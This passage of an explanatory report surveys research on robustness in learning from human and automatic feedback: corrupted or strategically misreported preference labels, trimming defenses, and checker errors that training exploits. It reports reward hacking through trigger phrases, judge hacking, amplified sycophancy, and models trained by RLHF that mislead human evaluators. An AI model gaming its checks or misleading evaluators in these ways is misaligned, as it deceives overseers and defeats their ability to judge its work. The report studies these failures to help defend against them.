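People also differ from sensors in that a policy can change them. Everitt and colleagues left open what happens when the learner's actions alter the corruption function. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that makes its user easier to please. Decoupling cancels the effect if the user gives every answer a more generous rating, but not if the user comes to prefer the kind of answer that is easiest for the assistant to write.

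## A limited share of corrupted comparisons

Everitt and colleagues limited how many states could show a wrong reward. For a preference dataset, the equivalent limit is the corruption budget ε, the largest share of comparisons that can be altered. In the contamination model, someone inspects all the honest comparisons before choosing which to alter. The learner is given ε but not which comparisons were altered. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) allows changes to the answers as well as to the labels.

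### Who might alter the data

The model most obviously describes malicious annotators who want the policy to misbehave, but it also covers careless ones. If 4% of annotators click at random, about 2% of the labels on clear-cut pairs will be wrong. A method that guards against the worst placement of those errors prepares for much more damage than random errors would cause, as the example of polished answers showed. But carelessness isn't always random. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent annotators gave lower harm ratings on average.

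Other annotators may strategically misreport their preferences to pull the policy toward what they want. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists inattention, strategy and ideology among the reasons to consider annotators' incentives before training a reward model. Strategic annotators fit the contamination model imperfectly. They do only the harm that serves their ends, so assuming the worst case overstates the danger from each of them. But a small ε may understate their number, because every annotator who cares about the result has a reason to misreport.

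### Annotators who exaggerate

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example of how an annotator can benefit from misreporting their preferences. Suppose one annotator cares only about detail and another only about warmth. The policy can write a balanced answer with 0.5 units of each, or a detailed answer with 0.75 units of detail and no warmth. The developer estimates each annotator's reward function from their comparisons and chooses the answer with the higher total estimated reward.

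| | Balanced answer | Detailed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the annotator who wants detail | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Value to the annotator who wants warmth | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 0.75 |
| Total if the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The first annotator changes the outcome by pretending to dislike warmth as much as they like detail. They gain 0.25 units, while the second annotator loses 0.5. A single liar can do more damage when there are more annotators. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case where a method tries to maximize average reward, but one annotator brings that average close to zero by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

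A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of annotators. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. When there are three or more possible outcomes, a strategyproof voting rule must either always follow the same voter or choose between two outcomes fixed in advance.

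A rule that follows one annotator can lose almost all of the available value. Suppose that each of 100 annotators has a personal favorite answer, worth 1 unit to them and almost nothing to anyone else. They all have the same second choice, worth nearly 1 unit to each of them. The second choice has a total value of almost 100 units, but the rule picks one annotator's favorite, which has a total value of about 1. The total is about the same if the annotator is chosen at random.

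Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this by restricting the problem and accepting a small incentive to lie. Their method estimates a separate reward function for each annotator and takes the median weight for each feature. If three annotators give warmth weights of −1, 0.5 and 1, the average is 0.17 and the median is 0.5. The first annotator can bring the average down to −32.8 by reporting −100, but the median stays at 0.5. Because of estimation errors, annotators can still gain something by lying, but the most an annotator can gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons each annotator makes.

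The guarantee assumes that the policy can adjust each feature independently. The choice between the balanced and detailed answers violates this assumption, because making an answer more detailed makes it less warm. The method also needs many comparisons from every annotator. Part of the guaranteed bound on its loss grows with k/√n, so if the number of annotators doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep that part constant.

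Voting on one question at a time also removes the benefit of exaggeration. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each annotator reports a complete reward function. For each question the system will face, that function counts as one vote for one of two answers. An annotator who claims to care 100 times as much still has one vote. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule out this strategyproof rule because each question has only two answers. But the low-income students in the earlier Pell Grant example would still lose to the majority. Another strategyproof rule follows the preferences of one annotator chosen at random, which would give those students the grant information 20% of the time.

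Developers could also pay annotators in ways that encourage honesty. Economists have designed such payments for subjective opinions that nobody can check, for example by paying two people when their answers match. Kleine Buening and colleagues think payments are often impractical. Paying for agreement also doesn't correct a shared bias, because annotators who sincerely overrate polish will agree with one another.

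### Fitting a reward to the most plausible labels

Mandal and colleagues' method makes no assumption about motives. Their method, trimmed maximum likelihood, fits the reward function in the usual way but may ignore a fraction ε of the judgements. It looks for the reward function θ and the set S of comparisons that together maximize

Σ log P(labelᵢ | θ), summed over the comparisons i in S

where S contains (1 − ε)N of the N comparisons. This limits the harm from corrupted labels, because labels that conflict sharply with the others tend to be dropped, and labels that fit in with the others have less effect on the result.

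Finding the best S exactly is hard, so the algorithm alternates between keeping the (1 − ε)N labels that the current reward function makes most probable and refitting the reward function to those labels. It stops when a round improves the fit by less than a small threshold. The resulting θ and S may not be the best possible pair, but Mandal and colleagues prove that they are good enough for their guarantee when the data are sufficiently varied.

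Trimming exaggerates reward gaps even when nobody has altered the labels, because it removes some of the honest mistakes that show how large a gap is. If the true gap is 1 unit, the better answer wins 73.1 of 100 honest votes. Dropping 10 of the 26.9 votes for the worse answer raises the fitted gap to 1.46, and dropping 20 raises it to 2.36. If the drift penalty stays the same, the policy will move much further from its starting point than the honest votes justify.

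Because a fitted reward function may still be wrong, Mandal and colleagues add a second safeguard for less varied data. They collect every reward function that explains the data almost as well as the fitted one. For single answers, they allow the average log-likelihood to be lower by up to

6ε√d + (2d/N) log(N/δ)

where d is the number of features and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The second term shrinks to zero as data accumulate, but the first does not. Unlike random noise, corruption therefore leaves an uncertainty that more data of the same kind can't remove.

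The learner then chooses a pessimistic policy, the one with the best worst case over this set of reward functions. Suppose the fitted reward is 1.2 for a polished answer and 1.0 for a plain one, but the reward functions in the set range from 0 to 2.4 for the polished answer and from 0.8 to 1.2 for the plain one. A learner that maximizes the fitted reward picks the polished answer, while a pessimistic learner picks the plain one because its reward is at least 0.8, whereas the polished answer's could be 0.

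The two versions of the Pell Grant example showed that a worst case depends on what the learner compares against. Mandal and colleagues measure each policy's reward relative to that of a fixed reference policy, so the choice of reference is another assumption that affects which policy looks safe.

### Why the guarantee depends on coverage

An adversary can corrupt at most a share ε of the whole dataset, but the corrupted comparisons can all be of one kind. Suppose ε is 1%. If 20% of the comparisons provide information about polish, the adversary can corrupt at most one in 20 of those. If only 1% do, the adversary can corrupt all of them, and the learner can't learn anything reliable about polish from the data.

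For this reason, every guarantee depends on coverage, the extent to which the comparisons vary along the features that matter. Full coverage means the comparisons vary enough along every feature and every combination of features. Mandal and colleagues also consider weaker conditions, which require good coverage only of what the best policy would do. A dataset with no comparisons of poems could meet a weaker condition if the best policy never writes poems.

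| What the comparisons must cover | Growth of the lost reward with ε | Reduction when ε falls from 1% to 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of features | Nearly ε | About 40-fold |
| The best policy's answers, with an extra condition on their average features | √ε | 10-fold |
| The best policy's answers | ε^(1/4) | About 3-fold |

These rates leave out constants that depend on the problem, so they show how the loss changes with ε but not how large it is. The "nearly" in the first row stands for a factor of e^√(ln(1/ε)), which is about 9 when ε is 1%. The last row is much less reassuring than the first, because halving the loss requires reducing corruption by a factor of 16.

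The square root arises because the log-likelihood is nearly flat around its peak. Moving the reward a small distance x from the best fit lowers the log-likelihood by an amount proportional to x². If corruption makes the log-likelihood uncertain by about ε, the reward is uncertain by about √ε. The ε^(1/4) rate comes partly from an algorithm that uses less information about how the best achievable reward changes with θ, so it isn't a proven limit.

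Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026) report in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* that earlier work on closely related problems had shown the best possible guarantee to be a loss proportional to ε, achievable only with full coverage. They extend the method to several agents, each with its own preferences, and achieve nearly the same rates in ε. Their first two algorithms would take too long to run, so they add a practical version that finds a weaker kind of equilibrium between the agents.

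The theorems also assume a lot of data. With 10 features, single answers and an ε of 1%, Mandal and colleagues' condition for the ε^(1/4) rate requires about 100 billion comparisons, ignoring constant factors. They also assume that rewards are weighted sums of known features. They have run only preliminary simulations in a large grid world and leave tests on language models to future work.

In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) use a budget that limits the total size of the errors instead of the number of altered records. They assume that each source of feedback has slightly wrong choice probabilities, with a total deviation of at most ω over K rounds of learning. This describes a persistent bias more naturally than a count of flips does. With M sources, their algorithm's total regret grows roughly as √(K/M)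 + ω, and they prove that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on ω.

They also show that treating such feedback as unbiased can produce a loss as large as ω√K. Ignoring constants, with one source, 10,000 rounds and an ω of 10, their algorithm would lose about 110 units, while treating the feedback as unbiased could lose up to 1,000. But a bias that never goes away eventually exceeds any fixed limit on ω. The overseer who overrates polish deviates from the standard formula by 46 percentage points on a fifth of the pairs. Over 10,000 comparisons, this gives an ω of 924, and ω keeps growing in proportion to the number of comparisons. The guarantee then allows the same average loss per round however long learning continues.

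*Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* assumes that an adversary flips at most C labels while the learner is collecting comparisons. Its algorithm gives less weight to comparisons that involve poorly understood features, where one false label could do the most damage. It sets each weight before the label arrives, so the adversary can't influence the weight. The bound on regret has one term for sampling error and another that grows in proportion to C. Both terms are larger if the developer cares about the worst outcomes instead of the average. If only the worst tenth of outcomes counts, the sampling term grows about threefold and the corruption term grows tenfold.

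### Removing the comparisons that could do most harm

Trimmed likelihood uses the labels to decide which comparisons to drop. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) instead drops the K comparisons whose reversal would affect training most, regardless of their labels. The method applies to DPO when the policy's log probabilities are a weighted sum of features.

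For such a policy, the effect of a reversal is easy to calculate. Let v be the difference between the features of the recorded winner and those of the loser, and let p be the probability that the policy currently implies for the recorded label. DPO pushes the weights toward the winner by τ(1 − p)v. If someone reverses the label, DPO pushes them toward the other answer by τpv. The reversal therefore changes the push by

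τ(1 − p)v + τpv = τv

The probability p cancels, so the effect stays the same throughout training. Its size depends only on how much the two answers differ, so the developer can rank the comparisons by this size before training, without knowing which labels are false.

Yang and colleagues divide the remaining error into two parts. The first comes from flips that survive the trimming. If s is the largest effect τ|v| among the remaining comparisons, K surviving flips can shift the average push by at most Ks/(N − K). The second comes from the trimming itself, since dropping K comparisons changes the result even when no label is corrupted. A larger K protects against more flips but discards more information.

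They tested the method on 160,000 comparisons from Reddit and flipped 30% of the labels to make the test deliberately severe. The policy was a linear model using 384 features from a small text encoder. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence over 100 candidate answers to each prompt to measure how far this policy was from the one DPO learns from the unaltered labels. Lower is better, but the score measures closeness to ordinary DPO, not the quality of the answers.

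| Training method | Random flips | Flips on the highest-impact pairs | Flips chosen to steer the policy to a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO corrected for random flips | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Reducing the weight of high-impact pairs | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| DPO with an extra penalty on moving the weights | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
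| Trimming with the extra penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| DPO variant for shifts in the data (WDPO) | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

No method was best in every column. Chowdhury and colleagues' correction for random flips came closest to the clean policy when the flips were random. When someone chose the flips to steer the policy, the correction ended up almost four times as far from the clean policy as ordinary DPO by this measure. This may be because the correction gives wrong labels a stronger push.

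Trimming did best when the flips fell on exactly the comparisons it removes. The remaining 0.018 came from the defense itself, since Yang and colleagues got the same figure when they trimmed 30% of a dataset with no false labels. Giving those comparisons less weight instead of removing them lowered the figure to 0.007. Against the flips chosen to steer the policy, trimming alone was worse than no defense. It removed only 42% of the false labels, along with many honest ones.

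The extra penalty, which keeps the weights close to their starting values, appears to account for most of the protection against these flips. In smaller experiments with 20% of labels flipped, the divergence on the Reddit data was 0.074 for ordinary DPO and 0.039 with the penalty alone. Also trimming about a third of the comparisons lowered it only slightly more, to 0.036. With 5% of labels flipped, the penalty did more harm than the flips. Policies trained with it had at least twice the divergence of ordinary DPO on all three datasets tested.

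A developer therefore needs to know roughly how many labels are false. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the defense discards honest information. Yang and colleagues tried choosing K by checking which value brought the policy closest to the one trained on clean labels. For trimming without the penalty, the closest match came from no trimming in 8 of 9 runs, although 20% of the labels were false. Outside an experiment, a developer wouldn't have the clean policy to compare against.

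### What trimming does to a shared bias

The contamination model covers consistent bias in principle, since an adversary could produce the same labels. But a method designed for it may still fail to remove the bias. The figures below are this report's own calculation, based on the polished-answer example. Out of 100 comparisons, 80 are plain pairs and 20 are polished pairs, where the overseer usually prefers the wrong answer:

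| | Plain pairs | Polished pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the right answer | 58.5 | 5.4 |
| Votes for the wrong answer | 21.5 | 14.6 |

Suppose the reward model can detect polish and the developer uses trimmed likelihood with an ε of 20%. This budget looks generous, because an adversary would need to flip only 9.2% of an unbiased overseer's labels to reproduce these votes. The learner can drop any 20 votes, and it drops those whose removal gives the lowest loss, the negative log-likelihood of the remaining votes.

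| Votes dropped | Loss per 100 comparisons | Fitted gap, plain pairs | Fitted gap, polished pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2 | 1 | −1 |
| 20 for wrong answers in plain pairs | 18.7 | 3.65 | −1 |
| All 14.6 for polished wrong answers, and 5.4 for plain wrong answers | 39.0 | 1.29 | Rises without limit |

The learner gets the lowest training loss by dropping 20 votes that were random mistakes in the plain pairs, where the overseer has no bias. Dropping the biased votes instead gives about twice that loss, because fitting a consistent pattern raises the likelihood and the overseer's bias is consistent. Trimming therefore leaves the preference for polished wrong answers unchanged, and a policy that picks the higher-scoring answer loses as much true reward as it did without trimming.

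Lowering ε to 10% makes the outcome worse. The best fit then drops 4.6 votes for wrong answers in plain pairs and all 5.4 votes for the right answer in polished pairs, which were the only evidence in those pairs that the overseer was sometimes right. The remaining votes on polished pairs all favor the wrong answer, so its fitted lead grows until it reaches whatever cap the developer has set on rewards.

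Trimming treats sincere disagreement the same way. In the earlier vote, where 60 of 100 annotators preferred a detailed answer to a brief one, the standard formula gave a gap of 0.41 units. With ε at 20%, the learner can drop 20 of the 40 votes for the brief answer, which raises the gap to 1.10. With τ at 0.1, training on the full vote would multiply the odds of the detailed answer by about 58, and training on the trimmed vote by about 59,000.

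Yang and colleagues' rule would handle the polished pairs differently because it ignores the labels. If correctness and polish are two features of equal size, the answers in a plain pair differ in one feature and those in a polished pair differ in both. The polished pairs therefore have the largest potential effect, and setting K to 20% of the data removes exactly those pairs. The policy then learns nothing about polish, so it keeps the starting policy's tendency to favor or avoid it. The rule removes the bias here, but it would have removed the same pairs if the overseer had judged them all correctly. It would also leave in place a bias that appeared mainly between otherwise very similar answers.

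## When training finds the overseer's mistakes

Trimming works on a fixed set of comparisons, but a policy in training keeps writing new answers and learning from their scores. Training moves the policy toward whatever earns approval, including answers that an honest overseer with a consistent bias approves by mistake. A mistake that affected 2% of the original answers can come to affect most of the new ones, as if an adversary had picked them. An exploitable error is a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger in this way.

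### How a rare mistake becomes common

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers to one prompt. Their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The starting policy writes each of the better two 49% of the time and the worst one 2% of the time. The learned reward is 60% true quality and 40% a spurious score that favors the worst answer. Suppose the spurious score is 1 for that answer and 0 for the others, which makes the learned rewards 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. Over the starting policy's answers, learned reward and true quality have a correlation of 0.82, so the reward model looks good. The best policy then depends on τ, the weight of the drift penalty:

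| τ | Share of the worst answer | Average learned reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The learned reward rises all the way down the table. True quality rises at first, because training also shifts probability from the mediocre answer to the best one, then falls as the worst answer gets most of the probability.

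Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive the general rule in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, which studies models' tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs. Training makes agreement more common exactly when the average of e^(r/τ) over the starting policy's answers is higher for answers that agree than for answers that correct the user. Here r is the reward and τ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The rule amounts to comparing average rewards when the penalty is strong, but a few very high rewards decide the result when it is weak.

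Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% score 3, so agreeing answers average only 0.15. When τ is 1, the average of e^(r/τ) is 2.7 for corrections and 2.0 for agreement, so training makes agreement rarer. When τ is 0.5, the averages are 7.4 and 21, so training makes agreement more common. A developer who compared average scores, or who tested only the stronger penalty (τ = 1), would not have expected agreement to increase.

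In their computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards often favored agreement and that this changed the policy's behavior in every configuration. They note that the effect nearly vanishes if the starting policy hardly ever agrees with false beliefs, but with a weak enough penalty, agreement still rose from 2% to 86% in the three-answer example. They propose using the smallest penalty on agreement that stops it from increasing, which requires the developer to know that agreement is the problem.

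### Delay, plateau and collapse

The clearest experiments use automatic checkers, because researchers can add a known error to a correct checker and see how it affects training. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two language models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They used a variant of GRPO for 500 steps, and at each step the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new questions. The table gives accuracy on 500 other questions.

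| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
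| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Random errors mostly delayed learning, as the theory of J predicts. The delay still left OLMo 13.5 points lower at the end of training when the checker rejected half of its right answers.

Systematic false negatives also caused delays. When the checker rejected answers containing a formatting mark, the policy stopped using the mark and then learned normally. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every right answer written in English, and at first nearly all right answers were in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to write text that the language detector misclassified, and both then improved at arithmetic. A policy cannot adapt this way if the checker rejects every answer on a subject, because none of them earns a reward.

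Systematic false positives had worse effects. One was a plateau, in which true accuracy rises but stops well short of what correct rewards would achieve. By about step 50, a checker that accepted near misses was accepting almost all of the policy's wrong answers. All four answers to a question then usually earned the same reward, which left the algorithm little to learn from.

In a collapse, accuracy falls, sometimes to almost nothing. The two trigger words had such different effects because the policy learned more than the words. Qwen put "Certainly" in front of mostly sound working, but with "python" it wrote something resembling a program and made up the output. The difference is even larger when the model gets 16 attempts at each question. At least one attempt was right on 90.0% of questions with "Certainly", close to the 91.0% after training with a correct checker, but on only 4.0% with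 "python".

Egashira and colleagues saw the same pattern with different random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. All these experiments used one arithmetic task and errors the researchers had designed.

### Why the initial error rate is a poor guide

The checker that rejected English initially rejected almost every right answer but only delayed learning, while a checker that accepted few wrong answers at the start could cause a collapse. Reducing the error rate could even make the outcome worse. When the researchers accepted near misses only above the right number, or only below it, the checker made fewer errors at first than when it accepted both, but final accuracy was lower, especially for OLMo. This is probably because one-sided errors teach the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

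Two other quantities were better guides to the effect of a trigger phrase. One is how often the phrase appears in the starting policy's answers. The other is its conditional advantage, which measures how good the answers containing it really are:

C(t) = average of A*(y) over the answers y that contain phrase t

A*(y) is how many standard deviations an answer's true reward is above the average for the same question. C(t) is positive if the phrase tends to accompany right answers and negative if it tends to accompany wrong ones.

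The researchers tested this by training OLMo about 60 times, each time with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Share of initial answers | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarer, with better answers | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| More common, with better answers | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
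| Rarer, with worse answers | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| More common, with worse answers | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A phrase that accompanies good answers spreads along with them, and training plateaus once nearly every answer contains it. If a phrase is rare and accompanies bad answers, training on right answers tends to remove it before it can spread. The dangerous phrases are common ones that accompany bad answers. The one in the last row led the model to repeat the question instead of answering it.

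A developer can count phrases without knowing which answers are right, but needs true rewards to calculate conditional advantage. Someone also has to suspect the phrase first.

How reliably the error occurs also matters. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not fully collapse. At 50%, the policy no longer exploited the error. At that rate, a wrong answer containing the word earned 0.5 on average, while a right answer always earned 1.

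The starting policy also affects which errors are exploitable, so a checker that is safe for one model may be unsafe for another. An instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, never wrote "python" during training, so the error involving that word did no damage. But when the checker accepted near misses, the same model collapsed at every tolerance above 0.01%, probably because it could already produce nearly right answers.

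### Errors that training does not exploit

Some systematic errors do little harm. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied a widely used set of programming tasks with about three tests each. Some wrong programs pass these tests every time. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of the tasks, using either the original tests or about 105 extra tests per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but after 400 steps the two versions of the model differed by only 0.20 percentage points on new tasks. The 95% upper bound on the loss from the weaker tests was 0.75 points.

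About half of the programs that earned a reward but failed the extra tests had real bugs, and the extra tests were too strict about the rest. Wrongly rewarded programs didn't become more common during training, even when it ran for twice as long, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. A likely reason is that each error was specific to one task, so the policy had no general habit to learn that would earn rewards on other tasks. Two other small models gave similar results, but Zhang makes no claim about larger models or much longer training.

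Gupta and Joshi likewise conclude from their 58 studies that the harm depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. They place Zhu and Kang's wrong answer keys, which lowered accuracy only gradually, among the errors a policy can't exploit. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a policy used a Qwen model and most of the tasks were mathematical.

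Whether a policy finds an exploitable error depends partly on chance. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, training against an AI judge collapsed in 5 of 10 runs that differed only in their random seed. In another, researchers planted eight biases in a judge. The policy never exploited two of them. It exploited the other six after 68 to 478 steps, so a check after 50 steps would have found no problem.

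In another arithmetic experiment, Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026, *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*) found that false positives also do more harm than false negatives at the same overall error rate. Withholding reward from right answers weakens the push toward them, while rewarding wrong answers also trains the policy to produce them. Tan and colleagues mainly studied models that reward themselves, for example by treating their own most common answer as correct. When that answer is wrong, training makes the model more confident in it, so the model gives itself more reward for the same mistake.

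False negatives can still bias a model. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) examined models that learned from AI judges and could decline to answer factual questions. Of the questions they could have answered, these models declined about as many as models whose right answers were rejected at random. But they declined 7 to 11 percentage points more often on the types of question where the judge accepted the fewest right answers. Using several judges might not help much, because most of the other judges rejected between 61% and 88% of the right answers that any one judge rejected.

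### What a training record cannot reveal

Rising approval doesn't show whether a policy is improving or exploiting its judge. In one experiment in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026), the share of answers an AI judge accepted on a fixed set of test problems rose from 57% to 91% during training. No combination of policy and judge detectably raised accuracy on those problems, and with two weak judges a small policy's accuracy fell to 9% and 2%. Accuracy on the training answers usually rose, which a developer could easily have mistaken for progress, but it rose because the policy's random samples moved closer to its single most likely answer.

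Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyze when this happens. (RLVR, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, means training on automatic checks.) They divide answers into right answers, accepted errors and rejected answers, and assume that the checker accepts every right answer. Let g, h and n be the gradients of the log probabilities of these three groups. Each gradient is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make that group more common. If the checker accepts a share p of all answers, and a share q of the accepted answers are wrong, the logarithm of q/(1 − q) grows at the rate

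p(1 − p) × [(h − g)·(g − n) + q|h − g|²]

The term with the dot is positive when changes that favor right answers over rejected ones also favor accepted errors over right answers. The last term is never negative and grows with q, so errors that are already common among accepted answers tend to become more common. In a simple simulation, accuracy improved when 10% of accepted answers were wrong at the start, rose and then fell when 30% were wrong, and fell from the beginning when half were wrong.

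Moya and colleagues then prove that the training record isn't, in general, enough to distinguish these cases. Suppose a developer keeps every question, answer, score and parameter update in two worlds, one where all accepted answers are right and one where some are wrong but the checker gives the same scores. The process that produces the record doesn't depend on which answers are right, so both worlds produce the same records with the same probabilities. A monitor that uses only the record will therefore raise false alarms in the first world as often as it detects errors in the second.

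Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong doesn't reveal which ones, and no correction based only on the record is guaranteed to be safe. Any rule that makes accepted errors rarer in one world makes right answers rarer in another world where the record is the same but the right and wrong answers are swapped. Moya and colleagues point out that a drift penalty has the same weakness, because it depends only on the policy and the checker's scores.

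Everitt and colleagues used a similar pair of worlds in their no-free-lunch theorem, and the same qualification applies. A person reading the stored answers may see that some are wrong, but only because they know something about the task that isn't in the scores.

### Auditing accepted answers

An audit establishes whether an accepted answer is right. Moya and colleagues use audits to correct each training step. They calculate the change to the policy that would make the audited errors rarer. This change could also make right answers rarer, because the same parameters produce both, so they remove the part of the change that would alter the overall acceptance rate. Every accepted answer is either right or wrong, so with that rate fixed, any drop in accepted errors must come with an equal rise in accepted right answers.

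If the audits cover all the accepted errors the policy produces, and the correction is strong enough to outweigh the reward for those errors, accepted errors become rarer and right answers more common. Under somewhat stronger conditions, the wrong share of accepted answers at time t is at most

e^(−λκt) q(0) + (D / 4λκ)(1 − e^(−λκt))

where q(0) is the share at the start, λ is the weight of the correction, κ measures how effective it remains after the removal step, and D is an upper limit on the pressure toward errors. The first term fades with time, so the bound approaches D/4λκ. Doubling λ halves that limit.

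To test the method, Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a very small language model, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was correct in those two digits but wrong earlier in the sequence, so the checker accepted wrong answers that copied it. After 20 rounds of ordinary training, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of accepted answers raised it to 95.2%.

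Auditing a quarter was probably enough because the policy was making one kind of error, so each audit also gave information about the unaudited cases. Zhang's wrong programs would be harder to correct this way, because each was specific to a task. Also, 30% of the examples the starting model had learned from were accepted errors, so the audits could find many errors from the first round.

Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler approach, replacing the faulty checker with a correct one at regular intervals. With the correct checker on every tenth step, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed, but preventing a collapse required it on every second step. In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct answers. The faulty checker then accepted everything, so the policy learned only from the steps with the correct checker.

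Fixing known errors may leave others uncorrected. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers retrained an AI judge on the mistakes a policy had exploited. This prevented all eight earlier collapses from recurring, but a new search found triggers that the retrained judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

Exploited errors become easier to detect as they spread. An auditor needs to check 299 random accepted answers to have a 95% chance of finding an error if 1% are wrong, but only five if half are wrong. The auditor must sample the current policy's answers, though, because an audit of the original dataset could miss an error that became common during training.

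### Training on human approval

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test with people, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They recruited 35 people to check answers to questions about long passages, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students to check computer programs, with ten minutes per program. The evaluators judged 250 questions per dataset without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF, and they earned more for correct judgements.

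The policies did not train directly on these evaluators' judgements. For the passages, the reward came from one of two reward models, one fitted to general chat preferences and the other to human judgements of similar arguments. For the programs, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest tests, which approximated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
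|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Passages, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The share of right answers barely changed. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so easier questions can't explain the rise. Evaluators also spent at least as long on the trained model's answers. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness instead, it gave more right answers and its mistakes misled people far less often.

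Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in that study's setup. In the question-answering task, the reward models never received the passage, so they could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded. The policy received so little of the passage that 86% to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. In the programming task, the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions. It also limited the length of solutions, and this limit may itself have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

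Chandna and colleagues repeated the training for the passages with the general reward model. They gave the policy and the reward model the full text, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer saw the learned reward rise while accuracy fell. When they kept the other changes but withheld the full text, as in the original setup, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the learned reward rose. They ran this check in only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study.

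Wen and colleagues said they limited the information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything. Their experiment is therefore better evidence about overseers who can't verify answers than about RLHF in general. When neither the policy nor the reward model can tell which answer is right, training can only make answers more convincing. When both can, training may favor right answers because they are easier to defend. Neither experiment tested a policy that knows the right answer while its reward model can't check it, which is the more worrying case for a highly capable system.

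*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in evaluators' ratings. After RLHF, more than 80% of answers received the top rating, while four kinds of misleading language became more common in a test set called Marketplace. This shows that ratings and misleading language can rise together, but it doesn't show whether evaluators became worse at recognizing false statements.

The results for automatic checkers only partly apply to people. People are less consistent than a faulty checker, and Egashira and colleagues found that a policy did not exploit the "python" error when it occurred only half the time. But in RLHF the policy usually trains against a reward model, which turns an inconsistent bias into a constant one. If raters prefer the answer with a certain feature in only 60% of otherwise even comparisons, the reward model still gives a higher score to every answer that has it.

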